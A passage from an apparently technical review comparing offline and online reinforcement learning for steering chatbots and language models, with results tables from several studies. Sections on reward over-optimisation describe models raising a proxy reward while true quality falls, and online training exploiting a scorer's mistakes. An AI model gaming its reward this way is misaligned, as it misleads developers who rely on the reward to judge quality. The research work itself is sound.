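The bot rewarded for cheerful replies also drew more positive reactions than the bot trained on users' sentiment, which had an elicited reward of only 0.05. People tend to respond warmly to a friendly message, and a bot has much more control over its own words than over the user's response. A company that wants happier users might therefore get a better reaction score by rewarding cheerful replies than by rewarding happy users, though later work gives more evidence on what models learn from user reactions.

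Jaques and colleagues noticed that the bots trained to elicit laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others, judging by counts of phrases such as "happy for you" and "looking forward". The reward did not target these phrases, but people in the logged conversations had presumably laughed or written "lol" after kind remarks.

The ranking of the rewards is much less certain than the cheerful bot's poor performance. Most totals have a margin of error of about 2 points. The paper concludes that implicit signals worked better than users' votes, but only two of the seven other bots had a higher total than the one trained on votes, and both differences were within that margin. The four rewards that also appear in the 2019 ratings ranked in a different order there, with user sentiment first and votes well behind. One clear disadvantage of votes is that users seldom cast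 them.

All eight bots also scored higher than the one trained with the same method on the combined reward, which received 11.30. This difference doesn't establish that mixing rewards was a mistake. Each person rated only seven or eight bots, so different people probably rated the two groups, and those who rated these eight may have been more generous. For the same reason, the anti-repetition bot's score of 15.48 doesn't show that it nearly matched the base model.

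### Did offline RL beat regularisation?

Jaques and colleagues base their claim that offline RL is a better option than regularisation on three models' sentiment scores in the chats with crowd workers. The bot trained with offline RL for positive sentiment scored higher than both the base model and a model that used Ghandeharioun and colleagues' feature regularisation.

The extra loss for that rival model only trained it to encode the emotion and meaning of what it read, so positive sentiment was never a goal. Suppose one user writes "I got the job!" and another writes "my dog died". The extra loss is low if the model's internal state shows that the first message is happy and the second is sad, even if the model answers "ok" to both. If the data contain gloomy replies, the ordinary dialogue loss still trains the model to write them.

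One model in the comparison was trained on the same score that the test measured, while the other was trained to recognise emotion. Unsurprisingly, the result shows that rewarding positive text produces more of it than learning to detect it does.

Feature regularisation improved conversation, as intended. Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 565 ratings of six pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained with the extra loss and one without, and found a significant overall improvement (p = 0.003). For VHRED trained on Reddit, the loss raised the sum of the five average ratings from 17.4 to 18.2. Users also wrote longer messages to the regularised models and laughed more. Jaques and colleagues' offline RL method did better at the narrower task of raising sentiment, but it lowered users' ratings.

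The models also differed in size and training data. The regularised model had 95.4 million parameters, about 25% more than the offline RL bot. This probably didn't hurt its sentiment score, but it makes any comparison of overall quality less reliable. The offline RL bot had also learned from 45,179 scored exchanges that the regularised model never used in training. A fairer baseline would have used the same exchanges and scores with a simpler method, such as fine-tuning the base model on only the most positive replies. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain in sentiment required Q-learning.

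A developer can use the two methods together. In the 2019 experiments, Jaques and colleagues applied offline RL to a model that already had feature regularisation.

### How did online training compare?

Jaques and colleagues didn't compare offline RL with online training under a KL penalty, which is the comparison most relevant to steering a chatbot. All their RL models learned from logged conversations, so the study can show what a KL penalty adds to offline RL, but not whether learning from a log works better than training on newly generated replies.

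Saleh and colleagues came closer, using the same chat website and the same type of base model. They compared offline Ψ-learning with online methods in which the model held short conversations with a fixed copy of itself. Each side took three turns after a random opening line from the training data, and a program scored the result. The combined reward gave half its weight to avoiding repetition, a quarter to asking questions, 15% to positive sentiment, and 5% each to staying close to the user's meaning and avoiding toxic language.

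One online model used REINFORCE on individual words. The other used the team's own method, VHRL, which also applies the reward to a hidden variable that the model samples before it writes each reply. This lets training adjust the general content of a reply as well as its wording. Crowd workers rated four of the five qualities used in the other study, all but empathy, so totals could range from 4 to 28.

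| Model | Training text | Total rating | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline Ψ-learning | Logged conversations | 11.17 | 3.13 |
| REINFORCE | New conversations with a copy of itself | 13.84 | 3.67 |
| Base model | No RL | 14.27 | 4.43 |
| VHRL | New conversations with a copy of itself | 14.49 | 4.26 |

Offline training lowered ratings by 3.10 points relative to the base model. In the 2020 study, KL-control Ψ lost 4.05 points on the same four questions. The drop in ratings after offline RL is one of the better-supported findings from this group, since it appeared with different raters and rewards.

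Online training did much less damage. REINFORCE lost 0.43 points and VHRL gained 0.22. These differences are small enough that they could be chance, and Saleh and colleagues report no margins of error. The online models could also learn some behaviours without ruining the conversation. For example, training against toxicity cut the share of replies containing a swear word from 1.5% to less than 0.5%.

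These results favour online training, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty. The offline model was penalised for moving away from the base model, while the loss for both online models contained only the rewards. But the offline model also had only a modest log of conversations to learn from, whereas the online models could generate as many as they needed.

Training a model online with a KL penalty would have been feasible at the time, at least for the cheerful bot, since Ziegler and colleagues had already used much the same method in 2019 to steer GPT-2 toward happier stories.

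## Which approach gained more reward in later tests?

Neither approach won overall in later tests. In a 2023 test on customer-service replies, offline training beat online PPO, but PPO worked badly there. On maths problems with several attempts, offline and online training roughly tied in 2026. Among offline methods, the simpler ones often did almost as well as the best, and changes to the data sometimes mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

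### Offline training against PPO

Sodhi and colleagues tested offline training against online PPO with a KL penalty, a comparison the 2020 study lacked. They first trained their base model, DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters), to imitate the human agents in three sets of conversations: ABCD (retail customer service), MultiWoz 2.2 (hotel, train and restaurant bookings) and TaskMaster-3 (film tickets).

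A reply earned 1 point if its meaning was close enough to that of the human agent's reply, as measured by a program called BERTScore, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore the share of replies that were close enough.

| Conversations | Base model | Return-conditioned training (offline) | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.276 | 0.314 | 0.274 |
| MultiWoz 2.2 | 0.130 | 0.176 | 0.147 |
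| TaskMaster-3 | 0.446 | 0.465 | 0.452 |

Return-conditioned training, which labels replies with their rewards and then prompts the model for a high-reward reply, gained the most reward in all three tests. Sodhi and colleagues write that PPO also beat the base model but scored slightly lower than return-conditioned training on ABCD.

They blame the KL penalty for limiting PPO's gains, but their results at different KL coefficients suggest another problem. A weaker penalty should allow more reward, yet PPO earned 0.259 at a coefficient of 0.1, 0.274 at 0.2 and 0.279 at 0.4. The base model incurs no penalty, so the best policy under the KL-regularised objective can never earn less reward than the base model. PPO earned less than the base model at the two lower coefficients, so it was probably failing to find that policy, although poor generalisation to new conversations could also have contributed.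 Its reward also fluctuated during training, from 0.272 after one epoch (a full pass through the data) to 0.268 after three and 0.274 after five. Better tuning might have helped, but none of these coefficients brought PPO close to 0.314.

The data also differed. The "offline" dataset combined new replies that the base model had written for the experiment with the human agents' replies. Plain fine-tuning on all of this text, good and bad, raised the reward on MultiWoz from 0.130 to 0.163, above PPO's 0.147. Return-conditioned training on the same amount of data reached 0.171, so about four-fifths of its gain didn't depend on the reward. On ABCD the share was only a fifth, with scores of 0.285 for plain fine-tuning and 0.321 for return-conditioned training. With GPT-2 Medium, a model four times as large, the share was just over half.

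The study also compared return-conditioned training on a fixed dataset with Quark, its online counterpart, in which the current model writes new replies at every epoch. On a fifth of the ABCD data, the two methods did about equally well at first, but Quark was ahead by the fifth epoch. So although offline training beat PPO in this study, the results do not show that a fixed dataset is better than fresh replies. Sodhi and colleagues expect the benefit of new data to depend on how well the base model's samples already cover good replies.

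On 100 examples, people rated the relevance of return-conditioned replies, which came from offline training, at 2.85 out of 3, compared with 2.62 for the base model (p = 0.004). They didn't rate PPO's replies. The reward covered only one turn, so the study can't show which approach is better at steering a whole conversation.

### Several attempts at a problem

Mu and colleagues compared offline and online training over several turns. The offline method, DRIFT, uses exponential weights. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with up to five attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of test questions solved within five attempts, averaged over three maths benchmarks and three general ones.

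| Method | Training data | Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning over five turns | Offline | 54.9 | 50.0 |
| SCoRe | Online, two turns | 57.4 | 52.9 |
| UFO | Online, five turns | 60.2 | 56.1 |
| DRIFT | Offline, five turns | 60.5 | 55.6 |

DRIFT and UFO differ by 0.3 points on one model and 0.5 on the other, which is too little to rank them. DRIFT beat supervised fine-tuning much more clearly, by 5.6 points on both models. An offline method can therefore match online RL when the base model already produces some good answers and a checker can identify them.

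The totals don't show that DRIFT did better on maths with both models, while UFO did better on the general questions, by 72.3 to 70.1 with Llama. Mu and colleagues explain that UFO strongly discourages repeated answers, which lets a model guess by elimination on multiple-choice questions. With four options and five attempts, a model that never repeats an answer is certain to find the correct one. UFO's lead on those questions may therefore reflect the scoring rule more than better reasoning.

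Mu and colleagues limit their claims to short tasks with a reliable checker and fixed feedback, and leave open-ended dialogue to future work.

### Does predicting future reward help?

ILQL, the method that learns Q-values from logged tokens, did best when the behaviour that developers wanted was rare in the log. Snell and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 small on recorded dialogues about images. The model asks questions about an image it can't see, and a simulated partner answers. The model loses 1 point each turn until another program can identify the image from the dialogue.

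People had already asked good questions in the recorded dialogues, so imitation worked well. To make the task harder, the team took off 2 points whenever the partner answered "yes" or "no". A broader version of the penalty also covered other uninformative answers, such as "I can't tell". The model had to learn which questions would get fuller answers from its partner.

| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Broader penalty |
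|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One-step RL | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

All four methods did about equally well on the original reward. With the yes/no penalty, ILQL gained 5.28 points over ordinary fine-tuning and one-step RL gained 4.94, so most of ILQL's gain came from predicting the reward rather than from repeatedly improving those predictions. With the broader penalty, ILQL's lead over one-step RL grew from 0.34 to 1.06 points.

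Snell and colleagues tested three more offline methods with the yes/no penalty. Return-conditioned training scored −6.70 and a token-level version of conservative Q-learning scored −7.32. Their adaptation of Ψ-learning, the KL-regularised method that Jaques and colleagues used, scored −10.05, barely better than ordinary fine-tuning. That result is for one offline algorithm with a KL penalty. The test included no online training, so it can't show how ILQL compares with the usual online form of KL-regularised fine-tuning.

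Tuning also affected these rankings. Each score is the best that a method achieved across the settings the team tried, and the team found the best setting by running dialogues with the simulated partner. A company with only logged dialogues couldn't do that. ILQL's scores had a standard deviation of 0.46 across settings, compared with 0.35 for one-step RL, 1.15 for return-conditioned training and 1.98 for conservative Q-learning. A developer who has to guess the settings therefore has good reason to prefer ILQL or one-step RL.

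ILQL's score also depends on how it uses its learned values to generate text. When Snell and colleagues used those values to train a separate model with exponential advantage weights, instead of adjusting the imitation model's probabilities, the best score fell to −5.96 and the standard deviation rose to 2.82. The drop in score is slightly larger than ILQL's lead over one-step RL.

They also trained models on 4 million Reddit comments. A toxicity filter gave 0 points to harmless comments, −5 to moderately toxic ones and −10 to toxic ones. For popularity, a comment earned 10 points if a classifier predicted a positive number of upvotes, and 0 otherwise. Some models learned from real upvotes and others from the classifier's predictions, but the classifier scored both groups.

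| Method | Toxicity | Upvotes, trained on real votes | Upvotes, trained on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | 0.0 | 9.83 | 10.0 |
| One-step RL | 0.0 | 6.23 | 10.0 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | 7.06 | 7.86 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −3.51 | 4.87 | 4.87 |

Filtered fine-tuning trained only on harmless comments but still produced some toxic ones. ILQL trained on both toxic and harmless comments and produced none that the filter counted as toxic. But one-step RL did as well as ILQL on two of the three rewards. ILQL did clearly better only on the third, real votes, which are much noisier than a classifier's predictions.

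Sodhi and colleagues didn't find the same advantage for ILQL over return-conditioned training. In their tests, ILQL worked better when it ranked the base model's replies than when it wrote its own. When ranking on ABCD, it earned a reward of 0.285, compared with 0.257 for return-conditioned training, but on TaskMaster-3 the two were almost equal, at 0.439 and 0.442. Return-conditioned training earned more on both datasets when it wrote the replies itself. The reward covered only one reply, so there were no later turns for ILQL to optimise.

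### Reward weighting, filtering and DPO

Weighting conversations by their reward improved only slightly on filtering in tests by Mukherjee and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions from six datasets covering science, general knowledge, databases and maths. In each three-turn conversation, a scripted teacher asked for an analysis, then deeper thought, then a final answer. GPT-4o scored the conversations for accuracy, reasoning, teaching value and other qualities, and its overall score was the reward. All the offline methods started from the same log.

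The table averages twelve runs, covering each dataset with and without instructions to write out reasoning in special tags. Refit and Swift both use reward weighting, but Swift standardises the rewards first. StepDPO learns from pairs of replies at each step, while plain DPO learns only to answer the original question directly.

| Method | Correct answers | GPT-4o's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32% | 5.57 |
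| Filtered fine-tuning | 61% | 5.70 |
| Refit | 64% | 5.75 |
| Swift | 66% | 5.78 |
| DPO | 53% | 4.62 |
| StepDPO | 52% | 4.61 |

Mukherjee and colleagues report "major gains" in reward for Swift over the rival methods. Its gain over DPO is major, but its average lead over filtering is only 0.08 points. Swift also scored below the base model in three of the twelve runs and in both further tests where the model could ask clarifying questions.

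The gain in correct answers looks much larger, but part of it probably comes from formatting. The instructions required the model to state its choice in a fixed form. In one of the clarifying-question tests, the base model got only 10% right on four-option questions, where random guessing would get 25%. Many of its answers may have been in the wrong form, an error that fine-tuning on successful conversations can easily correct.

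Both DPO methods scored below the base model in all fourteen tests. DPO's loss includes a KL penalty, but the low scores are weak evidence against KL penalties because plain DPO didn't learn from whole conversations, which are what GPT-4o judged. Both versions also largely stopped writing their reasoning in the tags. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the base model used the tags 75% of the time and the DPO models less than 9%.

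More data made a larger difference than the choice between weighting and filtering. On ARC without the tags, doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 raised Refit's score from 6.64 to 7.25 and its share of correct answers from 67% to 76%. With the tags, the score rose by only 0.13.

The team repeated one comparison with Claude 4 Opus as the judge, and Swift and Refit again did best. However, many of Claude's published scores for the base and filtered models are identical to GPT-4o's or exactly one point lower. This suggests an error in the table, so the second judge adds little support for this result.

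### When better data change the ranking

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how much a ranking of offline algorithms can depend on the data. Its method, BOOST, supplements the log with conversations written by a language model and learns a weight for each conversation. The paper applies BOOST to ILQL and to Monte Carlo regression, a one-step method.

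The tests used three simulated tasks. In WebShop, the model received more reward for buying a product that matched more of a customer's requirements. In Twenty Questions and a car negotiation, the reward was higher for succeeding in fewer turns. The larger datasets had about ten times as many examples as the smaller ones.

| Task and model | Data | Monte Carlo | ILQL | Monte Carlo with BOOST | ILQL with BOOST |
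|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen-3.5-9B | Small | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Small | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Car negotiation, GPT-2 | Small | 26.73 | 27.22 | 40.92 | 34.91 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Small | 1.01 | 0.38 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
| WebShop, Llama-3-8B | Large | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Car negotiation, GPT-2 | Large | 32.27 | 35.33 | 41.42 | 37.36 |
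| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | Large | 2.22 | 2.60 | 3.48 | 5.83 |

Without BOOST, ILQL scores higher than Monte Carlo regression in five of the seven rows, but with BOOST, Monte Carlo regression scores higher in six. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but the reversal is a good reason not to call either algorithm better in general.

Adding synthetic conversations without weighting them lowered ILQL's reward in five of the seven settings. BOOST's gains may come partly from a small validation set drawn from the same categories as the test, such as the same makes of car, whereas the main training data came from other categories. BOOST uses the validation conversations to set the weights and also trains the model on them directly.

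ScaleBiO, a simpler method, used the same validation set as BOOST but learned only two weights, one for all the real conversations and one for all the synthetic ones. With Monte Carlo regression on the small car dataset, its reward was 41.58, slightly higher than BOOST's 40.92. On the small Twenty Questions dataset, BOOST's reward was higher, at 3.46 compared with 2.80. Separate weights for each conversation can therefore help, but they don't explain the whole improvement.

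These results don't establish how offline RL compares with KL-regularised fine-tuning, because the paper includes no tests of an online method or of a method with an explicit KL penalty. The largest model compared in this section has only 9 billion parameters.

### What did training cost?

Offline training has a clearer advantage in speed than in reward. Sodhi and colleagues measured 1.95 hours per epoch for PPO, 1.24 for return-conditioned training and 0.48 for filtered fine-tuning. PPO took longer because it had to generate and score replies during training. The offline methods needed generated replies too, but the base model produced them before training, a step the team also describes as resource-intensive.

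DRIFT can save more training time over UFO as conversations get longer. Mu and colleagues timed 200 training steps on four graphics cards, including the time each method spent generating text. As they allowed more turns, UFO became much slower because it had to keep generating new conversations, while DRIFT's time rose only slightly and stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning.

Some offline methods, such as ILQL, need more compute when the chatbot is in use, because ILQL uses two networks to write a reply. Filtered fine-tuning and DRIFT each produce a single model that takes no more compute to run than the base model. For a chatbot with many users, this could matter more than training time.

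## How far does each approach move the model from its base?

At the same distance from the base model, online training has usually produced better replies than offline training on preference pairs. This seems to be partly because fresh replies keep the training data close to what the model currently writes.

To compare methods at equal distance, researchers plot a reward–KL curve. They save copies of a model at intervals during training, or train it several times with different KL coefficients. Each copy then answers the same prompts. Its average reward sets the height of one point on the graph, and its KL divergence from the base model sets the horizontal position. (The plot that Jaques and colleagues published in 2020 showed divergence over training time, not how much quality came with it.)

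Two models can reach the same reward after moving very different distances from the base. In the earlier three-reply example, filtering moved the model 0.41 nats further than the KL-regularised optimum did for the same reward. The extra distance added no reward, and the changes behind it may have affected something the reward doesn't measure, such as accuracy. A higher reward doesn't prove that a method is better either, because halving β raises the reward just by moving the model further along the same curve of reward against KL.

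### When more reward makes the model worse

The reward on the graph also has to track the quality it stands for. In over-optimisation, measured reward rises while that quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human ratings of every version would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score as well.

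As the model moved away from its base, the proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that this curve fitted the gold score under RL:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, for instance, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and returns to its starting value at about 148. Under this formula, the score always returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the constants.

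The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The base model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a'-b'd),$$

with constants of its own. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models slowed the decline. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from steering, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its base as a smaller model's.

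Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty and varied the penalty in a separate set of runs. At any given distance from the base model, the gold score was about the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the model settle closer to its base, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. A stronger penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, so the proxy overstated real quality by more. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Every run also used PPO's own limit on each update, which slows the drift from the base model.

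If the result holds more widely, a developer could train without the KL penalty and stop at the distance from the base model where real quality peaks. The proxy score can't be used to find that point because it is still rising there, so someone has to evaluate saved checkpoints with a better judge than the one used in training.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. In their experiments, best-of-n stayed close to the base model, since even picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL divergence of only about 5.9 nats. RL moved much further for the same improvement, yet its gold score peaked higher. A reward–KL curve can still show which algorithm gives better replies at a given distance, but a model that stays close to its base can still be over-optimised.

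Offline training has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The RL formula fitted these results too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length changed the curve but didn't stop the decline.

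### Does fresh text help at equal distance?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed where the replies came from but kept the loss the same. They used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss aims for a fixed margin between the better and the worse reply in each pair. In the offline runs, the pairs came from an existing dataset. In the online runs, the current model wrote both replies and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose between them, so online training used no extra human judgements.

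As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger model took the place of a human judge. It had 11 billion parameters, while the steered models had 770 million. The larger model relabelled the dataset and later compared each steered model's replies with those of a strong, fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

The team used four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chat Arena, in which people compare two chatbots. On all four, quality rose and then fell with distance. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and always reached a higher peak, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. (Earlier work had tuned that configuration for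 summarisation.)

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online runs did better because they covered a wider range of replies. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. This brought little improvement, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to online training. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so on the other datasets the order must matter. In the original order, each pair comes from a model almost identical to the one being trained on it.

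Offline training barely improved on the base model even when a fully trained online model wrote new, better pairs of replies to train on. It worked better when at least one reply in each pair came from the base model, because excellent replies are of little use if the model would almost never write anything like them.

The offline models ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60–70% of the time, while the online models did no better than chance. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that offline training makes the model a poor judge of replies. Among the offline models, ranking accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the replies they wrote.

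A model can learn to rank two replies correctly without becoming more likely to write the better one, because the ranking depends only on their relative probabilities. Suppose the better reply starts at a probability of 0.30 and the worse one at 0.60. If training lowers them to 0.20 and 0.10, the model ranks the pair correctly, but the total probability of all other replies, which nobody has judged, has risen from 0.10 to 0.70. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred replies fell in all their runs, most sharply in the offline ones.

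When plain fine-tuning on the better reply of each pair replaced IPO, online training kept its advantage except on Chat Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training, so the range of replies may matter more for some losses than for others. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the steered models grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

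### Does the algorithm matter?

Brown and colleagues compared Q-learning with PPO while keeping the KL-regularised objective and the supply of fresh replies the same. Their method, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), uses the earlier formula for the KL-regularised optimum, solved for the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

At β = 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled since training began has a Q-value 0.07 above V(s). Training moves the Q-value toward an estimate of the remaining reward minus future penalties, which directly changes the token's probability.

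KLQ and PPO were each used to train billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts or write the last reply in a conversation, with a range of KL coefficients. Their reward–KL curves were very similar, and most of the differences looked like noise. This fits the KLQ paper's proof that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified form of PPO. GPT-4o mini rated KLQ's outputs above PPO's at every coefficient, but that comparison used only 32 prompts for each task.

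So Q-learning need not move a model further from its base than PPO does. The drift that Jaques and colleagues saw with plain Q-learning probably came from using a fixed log without a penalty. KLQ also differs from their method by combining estimates over many tokens when it passes reward backwards, instead of relying on the next token's value alone. This gives errors less chance to build up.

### Repairing the offline constraint

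DPO contains a KL penalty in its derivation, but offline the penalty works properly only near the base model. Let ρ be the log-ratio of new to old probability for the better reply, minus the same log-ratio for the worse reply. At the start of training ρ is zero, and for small values the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

$$\ln 2-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The second term rewards the model for favouring the better reply, and the squared term limits how strongly it does so. If the current model writes the pairs, the squared term pushes the model in the same direction as a reverse KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this match fails offline as the model moves away from the one that wrote the pairs. The squared term can then push probability toward replies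 outside the data.

Their repair multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)},$$

where y_w is the better reply and y_l the worse one. This is importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. If both replies have become half as likely as they were at the start, the pair counts for a quarter as much. The weight can also become enormous, so the researchers cap it.

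Importance weighting was tested on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that summarised Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as the judge. At a weak penalty (β = 0.01), ordinary DPO and most of its variants scored highest after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. With importance weights, the model's KL divergence from its base levelled off at about 30 nats, and its scores did not decline. At β = 0.1, the weighted version moved further from the base than the others and also scored better, so the weights do more than tighten the constraint.

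The improvement in dialogue was smaller. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's reply to the dataset's chosen reply 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare it with an online method, so the results can't show how much of the online advantage the repair recovers.

The weights also limit how far the model moves from its base. As training goes on, the model becomes less likely to write the recorded replies, and the updates shrink. This acts as a form of early stopping, which protects the model from over-optimisation but provides no feedback on the new replies it writes. The method also assumes that the base model wrote the pairs.

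### Why can online training win without new information?

The advantage of online training is puzzling when its reward model learned from the same pairs as the offline method. A reward model can lose information from those pairs but can't add any, and having the language model write more replies produces no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

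Any language model scores replies by the log-probabilities it assigns to them. If the reward models under consideration can express exactly the same scores as the language models, and training finds the best solution, then RLHF and DPO provably end up with the same policy, so neither has an advantage.

Real training gave a different result. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used the DPO loss for both approaches, starting from the same model and the same human preferences. In the online runs, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each Reddit post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The paper's table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human one.

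| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the base model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

"Online" is used loosely here. The model wrote its replies in one batch, so a single round from the base model is offline under Lanchantin and colleagues' definition. The comparison still shows that using a reward model can get more out of the same human preferences than training on them directly with DPO.

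The researchers' proposed explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, a difference they call a generation–verification gap. On this account, a reward model can learn to judge from relatively few examples. RL then searches only the policies that do well by some simple standard of judgement, while offline DPO searches a much larger set with the same data. In support, they found that small reward models picked out good summaries about as well as large ones, while making the writing model larger clearly helped.

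They then tried two tasks where the gap should vanish. In the first, the model wrote summaries of only two words, so writing one was hardly more difficult than judging it. Online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was a summary's word overlap with a hidden human summary. A judge would need to know the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The score was 0.354 after offline training and 0.352 after an online round.

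Both results fit the prediction, but both could have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model that can't predict the hidden summary gives poor labels, which would make online training useless however hard the writing is.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also tests several rival explanations for the advantage of online training. One is that extra samples make the best policy easier to find, even if they add no information, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. Another is that reward models benefit more than language models from varied data. To test this, the researchers trained on a narrower set of pairs, written by the base model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and a further online round still raised this to 65.2%.

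That second test also shows the value of fresh replies. An online round that started from the base model, with new labels for its own summaries, reached only 58.8%. The larger gain came after offline DPO had trained the model and it had written new summaries.

*The Importance of Online Data* uses coverage theory to argue for a third explanation, that offline DPO can't control how far the model moves from its base where the data are sparse. This probably contributes to the gap, as the importance-sampling repair suggests. But in earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't completely close the gap. Reward models also did better than DPO on unfamiliar replies. The researchers accept this difference as real but think it also needs explaining.

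The generation–verification gap is a good explanation for why a separate reward model helps, but it doesn't easily explain Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled pairs. The preference model had already labelled those pairs, so offline training also benefited from judging being easier than generating. It still did worse on most datasets than training on the same pairs in their original order. Both the reward model and the timing of the replies seem to matter.

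The puzzle may not arise when training a chatbot to be cheerful, because a sentiment program can score replies that aren't in any log, so each new reply brings new information. However, the program can misjudge cheerfulness, and online training gives the model more chances to exploit the program's mistakes.

### How fresh do the replies need to be?

The replies don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied how often they updated the copy that writes replies. One set of runs used maths problems with checkable answers, and the other used WildChat prompts with a learned reward model. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 test and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, with GPT-4 as the judge.

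| Method | New weights for the writing copy | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, offline | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, semi-online | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
| DPO, semi-online | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, semi-online | Every 5 updates | – | 78.7% |
| DPO, online | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, online | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

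Semi-online DPO recovered nearly all the benefit of online training. It can also be faster, because many machines can generate replies in parallel between refreshes. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they shuffled their online pairs. Performance held steady with slight shuffling and fell only with heavier shuffling.

There are limits to how old the replies can be. On WildChat prompts, an interval of 100 updates made training too unstable. The training set contained only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates were already a full pass.

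These scores don't come from a reward–KL curve, and the online models may have moved further from the base to reach theirs. In the WildChat runs, replies grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. To account for this, Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted the reward for length when they chose which checkpoint to test.

### What does the model forget?

Distance from the base model matters partly because a model can lose abilities that the new training never tested. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and using software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers with online RL, which rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with each method and tested them on unrelated tasks such as programming and common-sense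 reasoning.

RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of old abilities, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new skill but substantially weakened the old ones. The same pattern appeared in a robot model trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

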